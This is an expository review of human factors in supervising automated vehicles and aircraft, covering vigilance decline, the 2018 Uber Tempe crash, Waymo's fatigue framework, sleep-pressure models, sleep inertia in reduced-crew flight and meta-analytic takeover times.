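*Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, by Sato, Politowicz and colleagues, describes a 1999 study by Endsley and David Kaber in which people and automation jointly chose targets to eliminate. People understood the situation better at intermediate and fairly high levels of automation, perhaps because they had more time to think, but they recovered more slowly from failures at those levels than at low ones. A good score on a questionnaire about the situation therefore doesn't guarantee a quick recovery, so testers who measure awareness still have to measure takeovers. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*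 (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

Reliable automation also changes where people look. Sato and colleagues cite a 1993 flight-simulation experiment in which constantly high reliability made people worse at monitoring the automation. Researchers call this *complacency*, and it is closely tied to how much people trust the automation. People can become complacent without a long watch, because they can decide in the first minute that the machine needs little checking.

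### Eyes on the road

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports a test for the vigilance decrement in a simulated automated car. For 40 minutes, drivers watched for vehicles stopped dangerously far into an intersection, among others stopped safely. As the drive went on, they detected fewer of the dangerous vehicles and reacted more slowly. These drivers had only one task, knew exactly what to look for and met hazards far more often than they would on a real road.

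Google lent early self-driving cars to employees in 2012 and 2013 and gave them no experimental task to perform. Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues at Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describe the programme in *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*. The employees had two hours of training and knew that the system was experimental and that cameras were recording them. Some used their phones extensively or took their hands off the wheel for long periods, and some fell asleep. By the end, every participant had shown clear instances of inattention. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of drives longer than 30 minutes and in 11% of those under 15 minutes.

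Part of that sixfold difference comes from exposure, because a longer drive offers more chances for at least one lapse. If the risk per minute were constant, the long drives would have to last about nine times as long as the short ones to produce the same difference. They probably didn't on average, so behaviour most likely did get worse with time, but by much less than a factor of six. Waymo also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that it should build cars that need no driver. The footage still counts against the idea that a warning and a camera will keep people attentive.

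Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. Attention reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also been told explicitly about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Given the small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

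The rate might be lower on a public road, because drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, and some may have judged a bag not worth braking for. But the result does show that a driver can be looking at the road without being ready to act. A driver who sees a stationary car ahead but expects the automation to brake has no reason to move. To act in time, the driver must also understand that the automation won't brake. Favaro and colleagues use the same distinction for Waymo's test drivers, but the two works are not independent, because Trent Victor is an author of both.

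In runtime assurance, a camera can show whether a human monitor is looking, but not whether the monitor would intervene. Each normal drive in which the automation brakes for an obstacle strengthens the monitor's expectation that it will brake next time.

### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe in March 2018 was a modified Volvo SUV with one operator. She was supposed to watch the road, keep both hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the full sequence. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

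| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; system predicts no conflict | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle"; system still predicts no conflict | Still looking down |
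| 1.5 | Label changes to "other"; system plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Label changes to "bicycle", now directly in the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | System sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

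Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, even though the operators' training covered such crossings and operators encountered them routinely.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried about violent braking for hazards that didn't exist. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave no alert. After the delay, the car would brake if its permitted braking could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, but would not brake hard to reduce the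 impact.

Uber's emergency procedure therefore depended on the operator taking over without a prompt. The system relied on her most in the situations that were hardest for it to handle, and in those situations it alerted her latest. She had, however, managed a prompted takeover earlier in the same trip, with the same phone beside her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

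The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver probably could have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the point of collision, with the pedestrian in clear view under street lighting. The board calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time. It seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact, which understates the margin because a car takes longer to cover the remaining distance once it brakes. A calculation based on distance, using the 0.92 g of braking that police measured at the site, gives the driver about 2.6 seconds to begin full braking.

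That is still not much for someone who has to notice a dark-clothed figure at night, realise that the car isn't responding and brake as hard as possible. A police officer in the same car later reported seeing a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

The operator's gaze record shows that her last look down was part of a pattern. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened 23.5 minutes later. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

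The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That fairly describes why the habit formed, but it can obscure the fact that she had chosen to do something else, against a company rule, whereas Mackworth's watchers were trying to detect signals and failed. Experiments on the vigilance decrement can't be used to predict how many people will break such a rule, and preventing it depends mostly on supervision, not on a better display.

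She showed no obvious sign of being unsuited to the job. She had completed three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award a few months earlier. The investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors rarely reviewed such recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule through these reviews. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked her recordings.

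Infrequent checks turned up eighteen violations, so managers should have realized that the problem extended beyond a few people. But checks prompted by reports can't measure how common the problem was, because they pick out operators whom somebody already suspected. Uber could have estimated how often its operators were looking at the road by reviewing a small random sample of recordings.

The operator also had no effective backup in the crash. Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems active and no reaction from the driver. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed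 perfect sensors, so real results would probably have been somewhat worse.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. These factors matter more to anyone designing a human backup, because Uber had assigned a safety-critical task to an operator it knew could fail and was barely checking.

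### Cameras and reminders

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars had a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. If the Tempe car had had such a system, set to chime after three seconds, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact. That would have left roughly two seconds to start full braking, which might or might not have been enough. The system would also have chimed at the other long glances in the minutes before, and the supervisor would have known about the habit on the first loop of the route, or more likely weeks earlier. Such a camera probably does more good by changing habits than by alerting a driver just before a crash.

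Steering-wheel sensors are a weaker check than gaze monitoring, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. Victor and colleagues showed that more than a quarter of drivers can be unready even with both checks in place. Monitoring can exclude the worst inattention, but a tester should not take a clean gaze record as evidence that a takeover will succeed.

In consumer cars, the safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive have often been poor. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they kept drivers involved. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. In another study from the institute that year, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. Over about 12,000 miles they received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. The drivers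 soon learned how the warnings worked and responded before they escalated, but kept doing other things at the wheel.

That fits Mackworth's finding that urging people to concentrate had no effect. A reminder brings the person's eyes back for a moment but gives them nothing to do. Breaks work better. In a laboratory task that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. A safety driver can't stop watching for 30 seconds while the car is moving, so a test programme would have to build such pauses into the route or let two people take turns.

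### A second person, and something to do

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had one person at the wheel of each car and another recording events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, the company gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB judged that combining the jobs removed a layer of protection and gave the driver a reason to look away from the road. Uber restored the second person after the crash.

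A second watcher in a car helps less than they would if the two people missed hazards independently. If each independently missed one hazard in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred. But they watch the same uneventful road, have had the same good experiences with the automation and can distract each other. The person with the laptop also spends part of the time looking at it instead of the road.

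Favaro and colleagues found further problems when they observed Waymo's two-person crews and held listening sessions with them. The person in the passenger seat can't see the driver's face well. Crew members took pride in not appearing tired and were reluctant to report a colleague they liked. Some timed their breaks to suit the other person. They also relied on each other to notice trouble, so each took less responsibility for their own condition. These observations concern tiredness rather than phones, and a colleague would surely have noticed a television show more easily than tiredness. A second person is probably good at deterring deliberate distraction but poor at noticing subtle inattention.

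Waymo therefore recommends remote observers as well. A camera system flags drivers who seem drowsy or distracted and alerts them immediately. Several trained raters then judge the video without knowing whether it came from an alarm or a routine check. A supervisor can suggest a break or have someone collect the car. This process takes much longer than an emergency on the road, so it can keep an unfit driver from continuing but can't help with a takeover already under way.

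Side tasks are meant to keep the person engaged. In Waymo's scheme, drivers comment on the car's behaviour and label what they see. If a driver hasn't interacted with the car for some time, a voice may ask about the current driving conditions, and the driver answers by pressing a button on the wheel. The timing varies so that experienced drivers can't anticipate the questions, and drivers may ignore any question when they need to focus on the road. A missed or slow answer triggers another question, and a second miss can bring in support staff. In more serious cases, the driver may have to pull over.

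A question about the road ahead is better than a game or a radio programme because the driver has to look at the road and understand it to answer. It also helps designers measure readiness, since a driver who fails to answer may not be ready to take over. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit to alertness is short-lived, so the questions must be repeated. Each question also briefly occupies the driver, and the tablet in Uber's cars shows that a task meant to support testing can draw the driver's eyes away from the road.

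A driver who correctly reports that the road is wet and that a truck is ahead has perceived the situation and perhaps understood it, but even perfect answers to such questions don't show whether the driver expects the car to brake for the truck. To find that out, testers have to stage situations on a closed track or in a simulator in which the automation actually fails to respond. The failure has to come late enough in the watch that the driver has stopped expecting one.

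## Fatigue, sleep loss and time on duty

Three safety drivers may all describe themselves as tired: one slept for four hours last night, one spent the morning fighting crosswinds, and one spent it watching a computer drive. Sleep will help the first and lighter work will help the second, but lighter work won't help the third, who had almost nothing to do.

Favaro and colleagues distinguish internal fatigue, which comes mostly from poor sleep, from task-related fatigue, which comes from the work itself. A person can have either one alone, and when both are present their effects add up. In 2001, Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock divided task-related fatigue into *active fatigue*, which follows long stretches of continual effort, such as steering in gusty wind, and *passive fatigue*, which follows long stretches of monitoring with little or nothing to do.

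A human backup to a reliable primary controller is prone to passive fatigue, even after a good night's sleep, because the job involves long periods of monitoring with little to do. Passive fatigue overlaps with the vigilance decrement, but it also includes a loss of interest and effort that may persist after the person takes control.

### Passive fatigue in the simulator

Dyani Saxby, Gerald Matthews and colleagues compared active and passive fatigue in two driving-simulator experiments published in 2013. They used gusts of wind to produce active fatigue and full automation to produce passive fatigue, and they varied the length of the drive. In the first experiment, with 108 students, drivers in the wind felt distressed and overloaded and tried harder to cope, while drivers in the automated car lost interest in the task and felt less challenged by it. In the second experiment, 168 students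 faced a simulated emergency at the end of the drive. Only passive fatigue slowed their braking and steering, and it also made a crash more likely.

But passive fatigue did not worsen ordinary control of the vehicle, so a tester who judged readiness by how steadily someone drives could miss a driver who would react too slowly in an emergency. Some of the slowing may have come from being out of the loop rather than from fatigue, since automation causes both. The distinction matters less to a tester than the slowing itself, because a real standby driver would have both problems at once.

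Drivers in *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (2021) got worse at a detection task after about 40 minutes of automated driving, and their brain activity changed at about the same time. Monotonous scenery lowered their mental workload, so a desert highway may tire a safety driver sooner than a busy town. The physiological studies are often small. *Comparative Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing Simulated Driving Paradigms* (2026), which induced active and passive fatigue separately, had eleven participants, all men aged 22 to 31. The 40-minute figure is a reason to test long watches, but it isn't a safe limit for every job.

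### Sleep pressure and the body clock

Sleep-related fatigue is easier to predict. The standard account is the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. *The two-process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) traces the model to animal experiments on what drives the daily sleep cycle. One process is a pressure to sleep that builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock, which promotes wakefulness by day but not at night.

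In the simplest version, sleep pressure *S* lies between 0 and 1. If it starts at *S*₀, then after *t* hours it is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *S*₀)e^(−*t*/18.2) when awake, and

*S* = *S*₀e^(−*t*/4.2) when asleep.

Pressure falls much faster during sleep than it rises during waking, which is why eight hours in bed can make up for sixteen hours awake. *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* uses the same two time constants, which come from a study of only eight people, and defines sleepiness as sleep pressure minus a body-clock term:

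sleepiness = *S* − *aC*

Here *C* varies between −1 and 1 over the day, and *a* sets how much the clock matters. *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025) puts the clock's low point at about six in the morning in young adults. In one of its examples, *a* is 0.12, and people fall asleep when sleepiness reaches 0.67 unless something keeps them awake.

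We can apply these numbers to the cargo helicopter operator, who handles three flights between midnight and 06:00. Suppose the operator normally sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 and gets up at the usual time before working the first night shift. The table models the body clock as a simple wave with its low point at 06:00.

| Time | Sleepiness with no nap | Sleepiness after a nap from 20:00 to 22:00 |
|---|---|---|
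| 15:00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Midnight | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 03:00 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 05:00 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Without a nap, the operator's sleepiness passes 0.67 at about half past midnight and stays above it for nearly the whole shift. With the nap, it reaches that level at about five o'clock, during the third flight. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has found anything in the brain that corresponds to the thresholds, so 0.85 is not a probability of falling asleep. The model is more useful for comparing schedules.

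Skeldon and Dijk describe staying awake above the threshold as "wake effort", an extra drive that holds off sleep. The model's originators suggested that light, coffee and motivation can raise the threshold. A control room in which nothing happens provides little such stimulation, so an idle operator may doze off under sleep pressure that a busy one could withstand. If so, sleep loss and passive fatigue would be a particularly bad combination.

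Scheduling tools apply such models to whole rosters. The software estimates when each person will sleep given the planned shifts, predicts their alertness hour by hour, and flags duty periods in which it falls too low. A planner can then move a flight, add a nap or shorten the shift and rerun the calculation. Steven Hursh and colleagues tested one such model for the US Federal Railroad Administration, using crews' work histories for the 30 days before 400 accidents caused by human error and 1,000 with other causes. The risk of a human-error accident rose as predicted alertness fell, and at the lowest scores it was about 65% above chance. The risk of other accidents had no reliable relationship with predicted alertness.

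Such a tool can identify bad shifts, but it can't predict which operator will fail on a given night. Its estimate of sleep may be wrong, since a new parent and a colleague who lives alone can work the same roster but sleep different amounts. The basic equations also contain no term for the task. They predict the same fatigue for a busy operator as for one who has watched an aircraft fly without problems for two hours, so a roster that passes the check can still produce passive fatigue.

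### What lost sleep does to reactions

The usual laboratory measure of alertness is the *psychomotor vigilance task*. For ten minutes, a person watches a display and presses a button as soon as a signal appears. The signals come at random intervals of two to ten seconds, and a response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. People hardly improve with practice, so researchers can repeat the test many times a day and attribute changes in their scores to alertness.

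Hans Van Dongen, David Dinges and colleagues used it in 2003 to measure the effects of different amounts of sleep loss. They kept 48 healthy adults in a laboratory and allowed them eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, or no sleep at all for three nights. Lapses increased day after day in the six-hour and four-hour groups. By the end, the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had missed one night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as often as people who had missed two.

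The participants did not notice most of this decline. Their ratings of sleepiness rose in the first few days and then barely changed, while their performance kept getting worse. The ratings also did not differ clearly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. An operator who feels used to short nights may therefore be a poor judge of whether to accept another shift.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the simple two-process model. For someone who sleeps four hours a night, the model's remaining gap to a new steady level shrinks by about 87% each day, so it predicts almost no change after the third day, but the measured decline continued for two weeks. Later models add a slower process that depends on sleep over many days, and a planner scheduling two weeks of night shifts needs one of these models.

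On the psychomotor vigilance task, people who have lost sleep give more of the very slow responses that matter most in a takeover. The task measures simple reactions, so it doesn't show how well a tired person diagnoses a fault. It also keeps people busier than most standby jobs do.

### Drone crews on shifts

The US Air Force's Predator crews have a job similar to the standby job in the helicopter example. They sit in a ground control station, often at night, and watch an aircraft that needs little attention for hours at a time. William Thompson and colleagues tested crews during their shifts in a 2006 study for the Air Force. Alertness, mood and performance on cognitive and piloting tests declined over both day and night shifts. The body clock alone can't explain the decline on day shifts, so time on the job must also have contributed.

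Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed Predator crews in 2008, about a year after the Air Force had changed the shift schedule to reduce fatigue. Fatigue had not fallen significantly, and about 40% of respondents reported a moderate to high chance of falling asleep in the control station while operating the aircraft. The researchers suspected that crews still had too little opportunity for sleep. A new shift rotation can't give crews more rest days if the unit has too few people to cover their shifts.

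These were self-reports from one branch of one air force, and they measured how likely crew members thought they were to doze, not how many did. Still, trained crews in charge of an armed aircraft had strong reasons to stay awake, and many thought they might doze anyway.

### Waking up to take over

Some operating concepts let the human backup sleep, whether that is a second pilot in a bunk, a remote operator who naps between flights or a driver whose car permits sleep on the motorway. A backup woken by an alarm then has *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. It fades quickly at first and then more slowly. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites evidence that it can last up to 35 minutes, and that people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

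Their report is part of a study that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned on *extended minimum-crew operations*. Under this concept, one pilot would fly a large airliner alone during the cruise, with the autopilot on, while the other slept for up to two and a half hours. In runtime assurance terms, the autopilot is the primary controller, the pilot at the controls is the monitor and first alternate, and the sleeping pilot is the second alternate.

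Pilots on European airliners may take a short "controlled rest" in their seats. EASA's guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes and adds a 20-minute recovery period before the pilot may take control. Sleep inertia can last longer than 20 minutes. Pilots in a simulator study also found a fixed wait hard to observe when something had gone wrong, and several called it unrealistic, especially if the person waking up was the captain. Some emergencies allow no recovery period. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the situation and put on an oxygen mask.

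*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator experiment with five crews. The first officer slept in the cockpit while the captain flew. For three crews, the destination airport closed without warning after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the planned rest and had the same engine fire about 40 minutes afterward.

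Crews with a newly woken pilot released the first fire extinguisher after 1.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.0 minute for the others. The difference is small, but with only two crews in one group and three in the other, the comparison could have missed a large effect. The woken pilots whose sleep was recorded had been in light sleep, and waking from deep sleep generally causes worse sleep inertia. In one of the three crews, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both pilots' tasks.

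In every case, a captain who was already awake led the response. The experiment did not test what happens when the pilot at the controls has collapsed or fallen asleep, which is when the sleeping pilot is needed most. A sleeping pilot can't notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and Rutten, Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. In an older simulation they cite, fellow pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation.

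Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly dozed. The conditions exaggerated the problem, because the crews arrived at three in the morning after about 3.6 hours' sleep and the captains could not have coffee. But the captains also sat still and contacted the cabin less often to avoid waking the first officer, which removed some of the stimulation that might have kept them alert. They hesitated to wake him even when the airport closure clearly called for it. A monitor who hesitates in this way can delay the switch to the alternate controller.

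EASA concluded that the study could not sufficiently demonstrate a level of safety equal to that of two pilots with current cockpits. The main problems were sleep inertia, drowsiness, incapacitation, toilet breaks and the loss of cross-checking. Healthy pilots need a toilet break after a little more than two hours on average, so during a long solo segment the awake pilot might have to leave the controls while the other was still groggy. The result does not prove that flying with one pilot at the controls can never be safe, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that might compensate for the missing pilot.

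EASA has since turned to "smart cockpit" technology for crews of two, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness. It had aimed to decide on reduced-crew operations in 2027, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). The pilots' union ALPA warned in *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews had not ended. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined ALPA's campaign in December 2026, and its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes the manufacturers' proposals as still active. Neither side's confidence is good evidence about safety, because unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell cheaper flights.

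Existing long-haul flights can't settle the matter. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, argue that data from flights with extra pilots do not predict the effects of monotony or sleep inertia under the new concept. On those flights, two pilots normally stay at the controls while a third sleeps. (Ries Simons was a subcontractor on the EASA study, so the two assessments are not independent.)

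Experiments on sleeping drivers involve much shorter deadlines. In a 2020 simulator study, Johanna Wörle and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly and drove worse after sleeping than after staying awake. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) reclines the driver's seat to 45 degrees for sleep. When the driver has to take over, the car raises the seat, sounds a tone and announces that the automation will switch off in 30 seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over by then, an alarm sounds and the car stops.

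A driver may be able to wake up, find the wheel and press the pedals within thirty seconds, but sleep inertia lasts far longer, so the driver may still be impaired for the next several miles. A test that ends when the driver's hands reach the wheel would count such a takeover as a success.

### Waymo's fatigue framework

Favaro and colleagues set out twenty measures for Waymo's test drivers, in five groups covering the time before, during and after a drive. The evidence for these measures varies considerably.

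*Education* teaches drivers and support staff about sleep, the signs of fatigue and what to do about it. New drivers work in pairs before they qualify to drive alone, and drivers with frequent or severe fatigue may need retraining. Favaro and colleagues offer no experiment showing that these measures reduce fatigue on the road. Training can persuade people to go to bed earlier, but knowing that they were supposed to stay awake did not prevent Google employees from falling asleep in 2012 and 2013.

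*Reporting* relies on a short survey when drivers begin or resume a session. They rate their sleepiness over the last five minutes on the Karolinska scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). Drivers who report 6 or more are advised to take a break and then repeat the survey. Waymo recommends that employers not use the answers to judge performance, so that drivers have less reason to hide fatigue. Although the scale is well established, drivers can still misjudge their own fatigue. Van Dongen's participants show that someone who has slept too little for two weeks can sincerely give a reassuring answer.

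*Alertness checks* use cameras and trained raters, who score drivers on a five-level scale from "not drowsy" to "extremely drowsy". Rubbing the face suggests moderate drowsiness, and closing the eyes for two seconds or longer suggests severe drowsiness. The scale is adapted from earlier research on drowsy drivers, but Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that studies have found problems with observers' ratings. Rutten, Zon and Roelen also doubt that eye-tracking works reliably in all lighting or through sunglasses. Even a perfect detector would react late to a two-second eye closure, because a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time.

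*Added engagement* includes the spoken questions about the road. Driving studies found that such tasks improve performance and alertness for a short time. Another measure in this group deals with accidental takeovers. A driver who hits a pothole may tap the accelerator and switch off the automation without noticing, which leaves nobody in control. The car gives an alert when the automation switches off. If the driver then does nothing, the car can give a second alert and notify support staff. The system can omit the second alert in an emergency, when it might distract a driver who took over on purpose. Favaro and colleagues publish no results for this measure, but it addresses a failure that would still happen, though less often, with better-rested drivers.

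*Scheduling* has the best support from general sleep science. If shifts must change, Waymo advises moving them later from day to day rather than earlier, and cites a study of electronics workers who slept better on that pattern. It also recommends extra breaks, which are supported partly by research on truck drivers' hours. Tired drivers can move to off-road work, which makes it easier for them to admit they are tired. The two-process model and Van Dongen's experiment both suggest that enough time for sleep matters more than anything a driver can do at the wheel, but neither shows how long a rested person can watch an automated car.

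Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research concerns tasks other than monitoring advanced automation. They publish no comparison of drivers with and without the whole programme, so its overall effect is unknown. Using several imperfect measures together is reasonable, since a driver who misjudges their own sleepiness may still miss a question, or a rater may notice it. But all of the measures may miss a driver who dozes off between checks.

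They also object to industry guidance that allows less specialised training for drivers of late-stage prototypes than for drivers of early ones. If a company relaxed its fatigue controls as the software improved, it would do so just as the job became more monotonous.

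## How long people take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments that timed how quickly drivers took over from automation, covering 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it sounds an alert or an obstacle appears ahead, and a computer records how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. The experiments yielded 520 average times, one for each group or condition, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

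The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment near the bottom of the range, people took 0.87 seconds, but they only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. At the top of the range, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds to respond. Response time clearly depends heavily on the task and the deadline, so 2.72 seconds can't serve as a general human response time.

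Measured response times also leave out the time the car needs to slow down or change course after the driver responds. Timing usually stops at the driver's first input, which many researchers define as pressing the brake pedal by 10% or turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees. The averages exclude drivers who never reacted, which makes people look faster than they are.

### From an average to a distribution

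Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but the standard deviation measures variation among the 520 averages, not among individual drivers. A designer who allowed for the mean plus two standard deviations would cover nearly every group's average but still miss many slow individuals.

Another number in the same work gives a better idea of the individual spread. Some experiments reported only a median, so Zhang and colleagues needed a way to convert medians into means. In the 14 studies that gave both, the mean was about 1.123 times the median, because a few slow people pull the mean up. If response times follow a lognormal curve, that ratio fixes the spread:

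mean/median = e^(σ²/2), so σ = √(2 ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48.

The worked example of the automated car assumed a median of 2.5 seconds and a sigma of 0.5, which is realistic because the pooled experiments imply 2.4 seconds and 0.48. With the pooled values, 99% of drivers respond within about 7.4 seconds and 99.9% within about 10.7. The ten-second transition period in the international rules for automated cars would be long enough for about 99.8% of them.

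These percentiles are rough because they combine very different experiments and assume that response times follow a particular curve. The slowest real responses are probably slower than these estimates. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from responses beyond even the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data can't establish how much time is safe. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, describe collisions as outliers in the distribution.

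The mean still helps predict the slowest responses. Across 397 conditions, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver usually also make response times vary more between drivers. If a condition multiplies everyone's response time by 1.25, it adds about 0.7 seconds for the average driver but 2 seconds for someone who already needed 8.

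### What slows people down

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of changing one condition while holding the others fixed. In the baseline case, the driver doesn't have to watch the road and is looking at something that isn't in their hands. The alert is audible, no other road users affect the response, and the driver either has at most 8 seconds before a collision or has been told to react as fast as possible. The last column below applies the spread calculated above to each mean and does not come from the model.

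| Change from the baseline | Mean response | 99% respond within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s | 5.9 s |
| Driver has to supervise the automation | 1.62 s | 4.4 s |
| Alert also vibrates | 1.80 s | 4.9 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 5.3 s |
| Other road users affect the response | 2.58 s | 7.0 s |
| No audible alert | 2.66 s | 7.3 s |
| Device in the hand | 2.71 s | 7.4 s |
| Medium urgency, such as 8 to 15 s available | 2.75 s | 7.5 s |
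| Low urgency | 3.43 s | 9.4 s |

The effects multiply, so the model gives a mean of about 4.0 seconds for a driver who is holding a phone, gets no audible alert and has other cars to consider. Assuming the same spread, 99% of such drivers would respond within 11 seconds. If they had 8 seconds, twice the mean, about one in twenty would respond too late.

In experiments that compared two conditions directly, using a handheld device added an average of 1.33 seconds to response time, while a visual task on a mounted screen added 0.29 seconds. Much of the difference is probably the time the driver needs to put the device down and move an arm to the wheel. In a separate experiment, Zhang's group found that this movement took longer than perceiving the alert and working out what it meant. A rule against handheld devices may therefore save more time than a better-designed alert.

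Experience affects response time about as much. Drivers responded 1.00 second faster the second time they took over than the first. They were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, for example because it came on a schedule. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the times in the pooled average come from drivers who had just practised. A safety driver who meets one real failure in six months is more like a driver in the first trial than one who has just practised.

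Alerts cut the average response time by 0.58 seconds compared with no alert. People responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, though that estimate comes from five studies at most. A driver who is reading can easily miss a light on the dashboard. Having their eyes closed beforehand slowed people's responses by 1.19 seconds, an estimate also based on only a few studies.

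Within a single experiment, where other conditions stay the same, people respond faster with an alert. Comparing averages from different experiments can suggest the opposite, since groups without an alert averaged 2.40 seconds and groups with one averaged 2.75. But the experiments without alerts mostly involved drivers who had to supervise the automation and were already watching the road, while those with alerts often let drivers read or play games. Even the comparison within one experiment makes unprompted takeovers look better than they are, because it counts only people who noticed the hazard and acted.

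Age had no consistent effect, even though simple reactions slow with age and some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around seventy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. It could also be that most of these times don't reflect how fast people can respond.

### Why less time brings faster responses

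The psychologist Heikki Summala argued in 2000 that braking times depend on a driver's motivation to act quickly as well as the ability to do so. A driver who has 20 seconds to respond can check the mirrors, sit up and put a drink down before touching the controls, but skips these steps and brakes when there are only 3 seconds.

The pattern is plain in an earlier review of 25 studies by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, whose figures Zhang and colleagues report.

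| Time available | Mean response | Time left at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

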